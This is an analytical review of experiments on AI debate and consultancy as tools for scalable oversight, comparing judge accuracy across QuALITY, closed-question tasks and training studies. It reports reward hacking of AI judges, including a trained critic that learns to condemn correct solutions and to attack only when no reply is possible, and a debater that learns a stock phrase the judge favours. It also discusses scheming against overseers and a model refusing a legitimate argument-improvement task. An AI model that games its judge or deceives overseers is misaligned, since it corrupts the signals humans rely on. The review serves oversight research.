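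The debaters' advantage in the two QuALITY studies also differs in kind from a stronger model's advantage over its judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the studies as giving debaters "privileged access to ground-truth answers". Their advantage was indeed one of access, but they had access to the story and had to work out for themselves which answer it supported. Much of what a stronger model knows is spread through what it absorbed in training, and Khan and colleagues note that such knowledge is not easy to cite or to verify with any particular tool.

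## What more persuasive debaters do to the judge's accuracy

Advocates of debate want to use it on future systems that will argue far better than GPT-4-Turbo did, so they care more about how the judge's accuracy changes as debaters improve than about any single accuracy figure. If the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, the debater with the correct answer should gain more from added skill, and the judge should be right more often. If both debaters gain equally, accuracy will not improve. If the debater with the wrong answer gains more, accuracy will fall, and debate will fail on the most persuasive systems, where people most need it.

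According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the hope that more persuasive debaters will make judges more accurate depends on debaters getting better at refutation as they get better at arguing in general. A debater who becomes more fluent but no better at noticing flaws in the other side's case makes falsehoods more attractive without making them easier to expose.

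### Making debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues created debaters at many levels of skill without training any. They took four language models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) and strengthened most of them during the debates, using one or both of two methods.

In *best-of-N* selection, the debater writes N candidate arguments. A *preference model* estimates the probability of choosing answer A or B given each candidate and a placeholder for the opponent's argument, and the debater uses the candidate that gives its own answer the highest probability. The preference model is never given the correct answer, so the method selects only for persuasiveness. The experiments described earlier used N = 16, while these used values from 1 to 32. In *critique-and-refinement*, a critic with access to the story writes several criticisms of a draft, a preference model picks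 the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the argument. For the same number of calls to the debater model, best-of-N produced more persuasive debaters.

Khan and colleagues combined models and methods to create 20 debaters. Playing every pair would have taken 190 matches, so they used the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records, and stopped after four rounds and 40 matches. Each match covered 291 QuALITY questions, and the two debaters swapped answers so that neither benefited from an easier side. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

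The choice of model affected win rates most. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 candidates per turn won 77% of its debates against the same model with one candidate. With eight candidates, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 18% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with 32 candidates. For GPT-4-Turbo itself, the benefit of extra candidates levelled off at about 16.

### Elo ratings, overall and for each side

Khan and colleagues summarised the matches with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare people who have never met. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is

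win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Only the differences between ratings matter, so one debater, here Claude 2.1 with a single candidate, is given a rating of zero. The other ratings are chosen to make the predicted win rates as close as possible to the observed ones.

Across three judge models, GPT-4-Turbo had an Elo rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60, each with 16 candidates. These ratings predict that GPT-4-Turbo will win about 76% of debates between them (1/(1 + 10^((−60 − 141)/400))). Results of individual matches can differ from the predictions. The formula gives the same GPT-3.5-Turbo debater a 41% chance against plain Claude 2.1, but it won 42%, 50% and 53% of those debates under the three judges.

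Khan and colleagues gave each debater an overall rating and separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. They needed the separate ratings to tell whether debate favours the truth, because every debater argues for correct and incorrect answers equally often. The formula predicts how often a debater with the correct answer wins from its "correct" rating and its opponent's "incorrect" rating.

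The gap between a model's two ratings measures how much it benefits from arguing for the correct answer. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so the formula converts the gap into the judge's accuracy. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64% accuracy and a gap of 200 points to 76%, which is about what the GPT-4-Turbo judge scored with the best debaters.

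Debaters can therefore become more persuasive without changing the judge's accuracy. If a debater rated 100 with correct answers and 0 with incorrect ones debates itself, the judge will be right 64% of the time. If both ratings rise by 100 points, the debater will beat many more opponents, but the judge will still be right in 64% of its debates against itself. Accuracy rises only if the debater improves more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones.

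### Opposite trends in debate and consultancy

As the inventors of debate had hoped, debaters in the tournament had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. Accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, although both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo. Kenton and colleagues later found a similar but weaker trend on a wider range of questions.

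In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Best-of-N selection made consultants more convincing overall, but it helped those defending incorrect answers more. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so they had more room to improve at the latter.

The judge's accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive, partly because of how the experiment measures persuasiveness. A consultant that persuades the judge in 90% of all sessions must succeed in at least 80% of the sessions in which it is wrong, so the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Debate has no such limit, because a debater can beat every other debater in the tournament and still lose to its own copy whenever the copy has the correct answer. The upward trend in debate is therefore more informative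 than the downward trend in consultancy, and plotting the two side by side exaggerates the contrast.

Still, the same selection method, applied to the same models, helped the side arguing for the wrong answer more in consultancy and the side arguing for the right answer more in debate. The main difference was that debaters faced an opponent. This is the study's best evidence that competition can make persuasive skill help the judge, though Khan and colleagues call the result only "weak evidence" that the best possible play would lead to the truth.

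The more persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while the less persuasive ones were more likely to repeat quotations or invent them. Since the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations, a high persuasiveness rating partly reflects skill at finding evidence in the story. That skill favours the correct answer, because a careful search of the story turns up more evidence for it. Persuasiveness that came from fluency or confidence might not favour the correct answer in the same way.

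Khan and colleagues did find signs that length can make an argument more persuasive without making it better. When they asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer ones higher. In the main tournament, the researchers rejected arguments outside 70 to 150 words, so length probably explains little of the trend there.

### Whether the gains carry over to other judges

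In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates. To see how much this mattered, Khan and colleagues repeated the selection with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. With these arguments, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill.

They conclude that selection works best when the preference model prefers the same kinds of arguments as the judge. That may be right, but GPT-4-Base was also strongly biased towards one answer position, so it may have been worse at recognising a good argument. The comparison also reused the ratings from the original tournament, which a different preference model would probably have changed. The rankings still give some independent support for a mismatch in preferences. Claude 2.1 with 16 candidates came fourth of 20 when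 GPT-4-Turbo judged, but seventh when Claude 2.1 judged the same transcripts and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

Human judges matter most for oversight, and Khan and colleagues tested them with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with four candidates (rated 79) and the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater (rated −60). Over 519 judgements on 32 questions, people judged debates less accurately with either of these debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. Both models were also less persuasive as consultants.

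The human results only partly fit the trend. The two weaker debaters produced very similar accuracies although they were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between the better of them and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that people and language models find different things persuasive. Extra selection also had no obvious effect on human judges. Across seven experiments with GPT-4 models, which ranged from no selection to 16 candidates, accuracy in debates that judges read as finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%. Each experiment used different questions, which could hide a small effect. The human evidence therefore supports the claim that debates between better models help judges more, but it doesn't show that selecting for persuasiveness helps them.

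### Training debaters to win

Reinforcement learning, the training method intended in the 2018 proposal, changes the model itself, whereas best-of-N only chooses among arguments the model would already produce. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic (2023) describes an early attempt with versions of Claude 2 on two-option QuALITY questions, with the passage hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The winning argument earned a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference between the two answers, and the losing argument earned a penalty of the same size.

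The training made debaters more persuasive. Later versions won more often than earlier ones, and best-of-N selection added to the gain. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them and thought the arguments had generally improved.

Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, on a separate set of 1,586 questions, to predict the correct answer from the two arguments. He trained a second, "blind" judge in the same way, but showed it only the questions and answer options. Their accuracies on 500 questions held out from training were as follows.

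| Training step | Judge reading debates | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

Radhakrishnan concluded that the protocol "shows promise", but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which reports a gain from its own training, describes his earlier attempt as having failed to show a significant increase in accuracy. The 4.6-point rise in the table came from training the judge rather than from more skilled debaters, because each row averages over debaters at every level of skill and only the judge changes between rows. When Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings, he found no strong effect.

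His figures support the view that more persuasive debaters do not make judges more accurate. The promise he saw was more practical. He had set out to learn whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate, and they could at least learn to argue and judge better. He attributed the lack of a trend to the limits of the models of the time, which may be right, but his experiment could not test that explanation.

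Another possible explanation is that the debaters never saw each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. However, Khan and colleagues found that one round of debate helped their judge about as much as several. The blind judge also had less room for improvement, with an accuracy of 67% compared with 48% in Khan and colleagues' study, possibly because Radhakrishnan's questions were not all about fiction.

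When one debater in the training experiments was stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on which of them had the correct answer, and the weaker debater often lost even when it was right. In early runs, which trained only the debater, it also learned a stock phrase that the judge favored, introducing its case for the wrong answer by admitting that the right one might look correct at first glance. Training the judge alongside the debater removed this habit.

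### Debaters who argue badly for the wrong answer

When a model argues weakly for a wrong answer, the judge's accuracy can rise even if debate contributes nothing. In the extreme case, a debater would give up whenever it had to defend the wrong answer, and the judge would be right every time. Khan and colleagues point out that this method would be useless in practice on a question whose answer the debater itself did not know.

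Khan and colleagues repeatedly met milder versions of this problem. When they gave the debater with the wrong answer its own prompt, with advice on how to deceive, the judge's accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. A small wording change in the consultant's prompt caused concessions on a further 3% of questions. Critique-and-refinement also made concessions more common, because a critic could demand evidence that the story did not contain. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to improve an argument. Khan and colleagues responded by giving both sides the same prompt and choosing prompts by Elo rating, since a prompt that leads to concessions raises the judge's accuracy but lowers the debater's rating.

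For the same reason, open concessions cannot explain the upward trend. A debater that always concedes when assigned the wrong answer loses many of its debates and gets a low overall rating, while its judge is very accurate. Such debaters would make accuracy fall as ratings rise.

Half-hearted arguing is harder to rule out. A more capable model is better at working out which answer the story supports, so its honesty training may weaken its arguments more when it has to defend the other one. Its advantage with correct answers would then grow with capability, even if the truth were no easier to defend. Suppose a model has an advantage of 200 points and half of it comes from reluctance to mislead. An equally skilled model willing to deceive would have an advantage of only 100 points, and the judge's accuracy would fall from 76% to 64%. The actual share is unknown because Khan and colleagues didn't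 test debaters without this training, although they suggest trying models trained only to be helpful.

The human debates on QuALITY give some reassurance. The student debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues had no such reluctance, and their judges were still right 84% of the time. With these more skilled debaters, judges were six percentage points more accurate in debate than they were with GPT-4, and six points less accurate in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern, though each difference here is small enough to be due to chance. Still, the human debates show that the truth can have an advantage on these questions against people who are trying to deceive.

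Radhakrishnan's results are less reassuring, because accuracy did not rise with persuasiveness in his experiment. Reinforcement learning rewards a debater for winning with either answer, so it should gradually reduce any reluctance to defend the wrong one. However, his study differed from Khan and colleagues' in too many ways for his result to be conclusive. He listed a test against models that deliberately scheme against their overseers as a next step, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work on deceptive models.

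### Optimising debaters without a hidden text

All the trends so far come from debates about a story the judge could not read, with quotations that a program could check. More recent experiments have optimised debaters on mathematics and code, where no story is hidden from the judge. Most of these measure whether the model being trained gives better answers rather than the judge's accuracy, and the answers can improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse.

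Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a trend similar to the one in consultancy. The researchers trained a single model on mathematics problems, using another model's judgements as the reward. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell, as the model learned to produce answers the judge rated highly rather than correct ones. Training through debate could reduce this effect.

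In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), one model proposes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, a second criticises it, and a much smaller model judges whether it is right. The proposer's solutions improved throughout training, but in the version with a rebuttal and a final reply, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first and attacked only in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The accuracy of a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also fell, but more slowly and by less.

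In that experiment, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, the opposite of the trend on QuALITY. The rules explain some of the difference. The critic always had to attack, even when the solution was correct, and always had the last word, whereas Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote at the same time and each defended their own answer. The published results also come from a single training run per condition. But the judge also had no verified quotations to rely on, and had to decide for itself whether a confident criticism of a proof was justified.

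*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) applies the best-of-N approach to programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with judges weaker than the debaters. Selection improved the answers. In some settings it also began to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and extra rounds of debate then helped. Optimising the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both sides. Most of the benefit in these settings therefore came from having a critic, and making the critic more persuasive added little that the experiment could detect.

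## Weaker judges who see the same question as the debaters

Before they settled on stories that only the debaters could read, Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Most of these trials failed, as they describe in an appendix, and this is partly why they recommend QuALITY to other researchers. Larger experiments have since had similar results.

### First attempts with GPT-4 and Claude 2

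In one set of trials, two copies of GPT-4 argued for different answers to questions from ten public benchmarks, including MMLU, and a third copy judged. The baseline was GPT-4 working alone, using whichever of four methods gave the best result: answering at once, answering after five worked examples, reasoning step by step, or drafting a plan and then following it. Debate did worse than this baseline on nine of the ten benchmarks. Taking the best of four methods slightly overstates how well GPT-4 does alone, since part of the best method's lead will be luck. But debate had an advantage too, because it uses several model calls and these methods can use just one.

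The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because models often answer them with popular misconceptions. Khan and colleagues offer no explanation for the exception. One plausible reason is that a model may have learned the correct answer but give the popular one by default, and an opponent's argument for the other answer leads it to re-evaluate its answer.

These trials are poor evidence about oversight because the debaters knew nothing that the judge didn't. In another trial, GPT-4 debated and a weaker model, Anthropic's Claude 2, judged. Claude 2 was no more accurate on tasks such as MMLU with the debates than without them.

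This is surprising because debaters with the wrong answer often conceded or argued feebly on questions like these, so a judge who noticed which case was weaker could have learned what GPT-4 believed. Claude 2 apparently didn't notice. Khan and colleagues suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit from them.

Khan and colleagues also wondered whether their benchmarks were too easy, since GPT-4 scored above 70% on all of them without help, so they tried GPQA. The judge needed little help on the easier benchmarks, but the debaters knew too little to help with GPQA. The paper covers the Claude 2 and GPQA trials in a few sentences, without figures, so neither trial is strong evidence on its own.

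### The same debaters on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested debate without a hidden text much more thoroughly. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to language models. Gemini Pro 1.5 made all the arguments in the main experiments. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google.

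| Type | Task | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY | Which answer fits a hidden story |
| Extractive | BoolQ | A yes-or-no question about a hidden Wikipedia article |
| Extractive | GPQA-extractive | A graduate-level science question, with an expert's explanation hidden from the judge |
| Closed | GPQA | A graduate-level science question, with no explanation for anyone |
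| Closed | MMLU | An exam question |
| Closed | TruthfulQA | A question that invites a misconception |
| Closed | GSM8KQA | Which of two short programs solves a school arithmetic problem |
| Closed | PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of reasoning follows from stated premises |
| With images | MMMU | A college-level question about a picture |

The rules largely followed those of Khan and colleagues. For each turn, the debater model wrote four arguments and then chose one as the most persuasive.

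One of the arithmetic problems is to work out how long Joy needs to read 120 pages if she can read 8 pages in 20 minutes. The judge has to choose between two programs, only one of which gives the right answer of five hours. A judge that can follow the code doesn't need the debate here, but one that can't may struggle to follow an argument about it.

The contrast between extractive and closed questions is better controlled than any comparison of separate studies, because the debaters, judges and rules stayed the same whether or not there was a hidden text. The two types still differ in subject and difficulty, and the extractive tasks also differ from one another. A model may have already learned the facts in a Wikipedia article, which Kenton and colleagues list as a drawback of BoolQ. This makes BoolQ's information gap narrower than QuALITY's.

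The two GPQA tasks should avoid these problems because they use the same science questions, but they are a flawed test of hidden evidence. In the extractive version, the hidden text is an expert's explanation of why the correct answer is correct, so a debater with the wrong answer has to find support in a document that refutes it. A QuALITY story usually contains some support for both sides. If a judge does better on the extractive version of GPQA, that may be because the debate favored the side with the correct answer.

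The sample is also small for comparing single tasks. With 128 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Kenton and colleagues plot each task separately and report that debate beat consultancy on all nine, including both versions of GPQA. But their significance tests pool the tasks of each type. Pooling the five closed tasks cuts the margin to about three and a half points, and the comparisons with unaided accuracy are based on these pooled results.

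### Debate against unaided answering, judge by judge

On extractive questions, the results resembled those of Khan and colleagues. Three of the four judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant or with no help. On closed questions, debate again beat consultancy, a result nobody had shown before outside QuALITY, but it had no consistent advantage over judges answering alone.

| Judge | Extractive questions: debate compared with unaided | Closed questions: debate compared with unaided |
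|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The p-values come from a permutation test. Each question has one result with debate and one without. The test randomly swaps these labels thousands of times and counts how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5 on closed questions, this happened about 4% of the time.

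Kenton and colleagues set aside two judges when interpreting the closed results. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from any protocol. They consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges and conclude that debate gave a small benefit or none.

"Small or none" is a fair reading, but the "small" depends on a single result, the one for GPT-3.5. To count as significant at the usual 5% level, a result should have a p-value below about 0.025 if it is one of two tests, or about 0.0125 if it is one of four. GPT-3.5's result meets neither threshold. The effect could easily be real, but the result would need repeating.

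Setting Gemini Pro 1.5 aside is easy to justify, since it was predictable before the experiment that the model would reveal little about weak judges. Kenton and colleagues found that when the model chose an answer for itself, it was right on 84% of closed questions. There were therefore about five right answers that a debate might overturn for every wrong one it might correct.

The case for setting Gemma 7B aside is weaker. Of the four judges, it was the furthest below its debaters in ability, which puts it closest to the position of a person overseeing a much more capable system. If debate helps only judges who are nearly as capable as the debaters, its use is seriously limited. But Gemma 7B also had trouble with the task itself. It gained nothing from debates about hidden texts either, and when the researchers added six worked examples to its instructions, it could no longer give usable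 answers to debates on three of the tasks, which they attributed to the length of the prompt. A judge that can't follow a long transcript isn't much like a human judge, however far its ability is below the debaters'.

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with pictures, because the other judges handled only text. Its accuracy with debate was not significantly different from its accuracy alone (p = 0.11), while consultancy made it significantly less accurate. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can mislead a judge who would have been right alone, so consultancy is easy to beat on questions like these. Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline.

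On extractive questions, every judge did best when it could read the article for itself. Even Gemma 7B, a small model, did better with the whole article than with a debate between two much stronger models quoting from it. The researchers conclude that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model". So debate had a clear advantage only when the researchers withheld the article from the judge.

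### Changes to the set-up

Kenton and colleagues tried several variations of the debate rules on closed questions and found that hardly any of them affected how well debate did.

Cutting both protocols from three rounds to one, which left only the opening statements, had no significant effect on how well the judges did. Khan and colleagues had found the same for debates on QuALITY, where a good quotation in the first round may settle the question. The result is less expected on closed questions, where rebuttals might matter more because an argument about a calculation can go wrong at a step that only an opponent would point out. It also made no difference whether the two sides wrote at the same time or in turn, although taking turns gives the second debater the last word.

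Letting debaters choose the best of four arguments raised their Elo ratings without significantly raising the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because choosing the most persuasive of several drafts approximates training a model to persuade, but takes less compute. However, choosing from four drafts is weak selection, and Khan and colleagues used up to 32. The debater model also made the choice itself, so it picked the argument it found most persuasive rather than the one a weaker judge would.

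Giving the judge up to six worked examples brought no significant improvement. Asking it to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made it less accurate, which is odd because step-by-step reasoning usually helps models on questions of this kind. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that reasons for itself gives less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own.

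### More persuasive debaters

The upward trend in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY was also much weaker on closed questions. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without the choice of four arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged the debates, which consisted only of opening statements. The two studies' ratings aren't directly comparable because Kenton and colleagues' Elo formula divides rating differences by 500 rather than 400, so a 100-point lead means winning 61% of debates instead of 64%.

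On extractive questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On closed questions, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and accuracy was about the same whoever was debating. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one. This advantage was often larger on closed questions than on extractive ones, but it did not clearly grow with the debater's skill on closed questions.

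Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's dependence on the debaters. A judge that can't read the text has to guess when a debater is poor, but on a closed question it can use its own knowledge. This is also consistent with the advantage of the correct side. A judge that already favors the right answer will vote for whoever defends it, so that debater will seem persuasive even if the arguments had no effect on the vote.

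A flat trend is therefore expected with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, because it could answer most of the questions and no debater was stronger than it was. Gemini Pro 1.0 is a more relevant judge, and its results were somewhat similar, though more favorable to Gemma 7B. The tournament consisted of 512 debates spread evenly over the tasks, so each pair of debaters met only about 30 times on closed questions. With so few debates, a modest upward slope could easily be missed.

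A smaller experiment on school mathematics had similar results with different models. It used 100 questions from GSM8K, each paired with a wrong answer and a false proof written by a model. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took part in single-round debates, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. Debate was slightly better than consultancy, but it did not consistently beat the judges' unaided accuracy and did not become more useful as the debaters' ratings rose.

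In that experiment, GPT-4o was among the strongest models, yet none of the four judges placed it higher than fifth out of seven, and the Llama 2 7B judge placed it last. When GPT-4o was the judge, it ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, first. Some judges also seemed to favour their own model or a related one. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the larger Llama 2 model. Kenton and colleagues suspected a similar bias because their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest.

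If ratings on closed questions depend this much on style and family resemblance, a flat trend is weaker evidence against debate than it appears. The trend may be flat because better debaters don't help the judge, or because the ratings don't accurately measure debating skill. On QuALITY, higher-rated debaters at least made better use of genuine quotations. Mathematics debates of this kind have no equally simple sign of quality, at least for judges who can't follow the mathematics.

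### Why the gain disappears

Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues suggest several reasons why debate helps so little when nothing is hidden from the judge. The simplest, which Khan and colleagues point out, is that a judge with the same information as the debaters can rely on its own expertise and ignore the transcript entirely. A consultancy transcript from Kenton and colleagues shows a judge drawing on its own knowledge. The consultant, assigned a wrong answer, claims that a program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asks for the names of the program and the player, and mentions that this event is less well known than AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol. The consultant becomes vague, and the judge chooses 2016. The judge cites the consultant's evasiveness as its reason, but it had a rival answer in mind from the start.

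Two of the four judges, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, were less accurate with debates than without them, so they were not simply ignoring the debates. The arguments led them to abandon correct answers. Judges may give too little weight to debates that favor the right answer and too much to debates that favor the wrong one, and average accuracy can't separate these two errors.

The debaters' lack of knowledge explains Khan and colleagues' trial on GPQA better than it explains the later results. Gemini Pro 1.5 could answer 84% of the closed questions, so on most of them at least one debater had a sound case to make, yet the weaker judges still gained little. The 84% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty, so ignorance may still have held the debaters back on GPQA.

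Kenton and colleagues suspect that training has prepared the judge models to answer questions, not to adjudicate. Developers and users mostly give models direct questions, so a transcript of two debaters arguing opposite sides is unfamiliar to them. Consistent with this, judges favoured one answer position over the other more strongly in debates than when answering directly, which suggests that they were less sure how to decide.

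Gemini Pro 1.5's mistakes as a judge are more direct evidence. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that it judged wrongly, half of them from PrOntoQA. PrOntoQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the premises are invented or simplified and the wrong chain of reasoning is the right one with its statements negated. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater often identified the exact flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

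The 12 mistakes on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly. In two more, the judge was inattentive and the dishonest debater steered it towards only part of the question. One mistake was another logical error, and the judge could have avoided the last only by checking facts outside the debate. Kenton and colleagues looked only at mistakes, so their sample can't show how often a rebuttal succeeded. They also took the sample from the one judge that was no weaker than its debaters. Still, the mistakes show that a correct and relevant objection sometimes fails to persuade the judge.

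If poor adjudication is the problem, training should help, and on QuALITY it did. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates collected by Michael and colleagues. When trained to name the correct answer, it judged about as well as Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse. Four worked examples also raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points, and Radhakrishnan's trained judge improved with practice. However, all of these results come from debates about stories the judge could not read, and the six worked examples that Kenton and colleagues gave their judges made no significant difference. None of these studies tested whether a trained judge would beat its own unaided accuracy on closed questions.

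Poor judging alone can't explain the contrast between the two types of question, because the same untrained judges gained from debates on extractive questions. Much of the contrast probably comes from differences in the judges' unaided accuracy. A judge that picks the right side in 76% of debates, as GPT-4-Turbo did on QuALITY, gains 28 points from debate if its unaided accuracy is 48%, but loses 8 points if its unaided accuracy is 84%. Hiding the text keeps unaided accuracy near 50%, so even a mediocre judge gains from debate. To gain from debate on closed questions, a judge has to be better at weighing arguments than at answering, or know when to trust its own answer over the debate.

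The hidden text also supplies quotations that a program can verify and a judge can easily understand. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing more capable systems will have such a verification tool. In the PrOntoQA debates, the evidence was just as reliable, because the premises were part of the question and everyone could read them. The judge still had to make the inference correctly, and it failed at this step. Without hidden text, the judge therefore needs the debaters less, and what they can offer is harder to use.

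None of these debaters were trained to debate, and the theoretical guarantees for debate cover only debaters trained against the judge until neither can do better. Kenton and colleagues stress this and describe their results as weakly promising. Trained debaters might learn to state an objection so plainly that a weak judge can't miss it, but they might equally learn to condemn correct solutions, as the critic trained on competition mathematics did.

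## How the choice of baseline shapes the reported gain

Debate could beat consultancy on every closed task and still barely improve on leaving the judge alone, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can be worse for the judge than no adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) shows the same effect with human judges, who assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate finished about ten points ahead of consultancy but raised accuracy by only about seven. The other three points came from the harm done by consultancy and from debate's higher starting accuracy.

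Debate can even outperform consultancy while making judges less accurate. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, model judges' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy and from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Their final accuracy was about two points higher with debate than with consultancy.

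### What a credulous judge scores

Let r be how often the judge believes a consultant who is right, and w how often the judge believes one who is wrong. Since assigned consultants are wrong half the time,

accuracy with assigned consultancy = ½r + ½(1 − w) = ½ + ½(r − w)

Only the difference between r and w matters, so a judge who believes everything scores 50%, however much the consultant knows. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own answer and is right with frequency a,

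accuracy with open consultancy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

and the judge who believes everything scores a. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions and 84% of closed ones. Complete trust would have scored 50% with assigned answers and 88% or 84% with chosen ones. The table adds two less trusting judges, with invented values of r and w.

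| How often the judge believes the consultant | Assigned consultancy | Open, closed questions | Open, extractive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 50% | 84% | 88% |
| 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong | 50% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% when it is right, 60% when it is wrong | 65% | 82% | 84% |

The judge in the last row has some ability to tell good advice from bad, which raises its score in assigned consultancy. In open consultancy it would score higher by always agreeing with the consultant. Out of 100 closed questions, the consultant gets 84 right and 16 wrong. The judge disbelieves a tenth of the right answers, which loses 8.4, and 40% of the wrong ones, which catches only 6.4.

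The choice matters a great deal for the best-known model result on QuALITY, in which GPT-4-Turbo as judge scored 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Quanta Magazine reported the 54% as the score in "debate-free tests", barely better than flipping a coin, which could easily mislead readers about how well such models do without debate. The consultant was also GPT-4-Turbo, which got 92.5% right when it simply read the story and answered. The judge believed the consultant about 94% of the time when it argued for the right answer and about 86% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. If the consultant had argued for its own choices, the same judge would have scored roughly 0.925 × 0.94 + 0.075 × 0.14, or 88%, which is 12 points above the debate score. This is an estimate, since nobody ran that condition, but it doesn't depend much on how well the judge detects wrong choices, because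 they are so rare that the judge's success with them contributes only one of the 88 points.

Credulity explains less of the ten-point gap that human judges had between debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues attributed only 14% of these judges' errors in consultancy to agreeing with a wrong consultant who had offered no plausible evidence.

### What the harsh baseline is for

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, so 50% is the right score for a judge who believes everything. Such a judge rewards a model equally for true and false answers, so training on the judge's approval does not favor true answers, even if the model is already right 88% of the time.

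Fabien Roger, who proposed the alternative in *Open consultancy* (2024), thinks letting the model choose its side can also work when the model is trying to deceive its overseers. In his version, training rewards the consultant for convincing the judge, so the consultant picks whichever side will earn the most reward. If the best case for the correct answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, even a scheming consultant learns to pick the correct answer. After training, the overseer adopts the consultant's choice without asking the judge again.

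Roger argues that trained open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the correct answer is slightly easier to defend on average, but luck mostly determines how convincing any particular argument is. A debate compares one argument from each side, so luck decides most debates and the judge is right little more than half the time. A consultant who can't predict the luck does best by always arguing for the correct answer, which has the better average. Roger gave trained open consultancy a 0.7 probability of beating both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY, and a 0.5 probability of doing so on GPQA.

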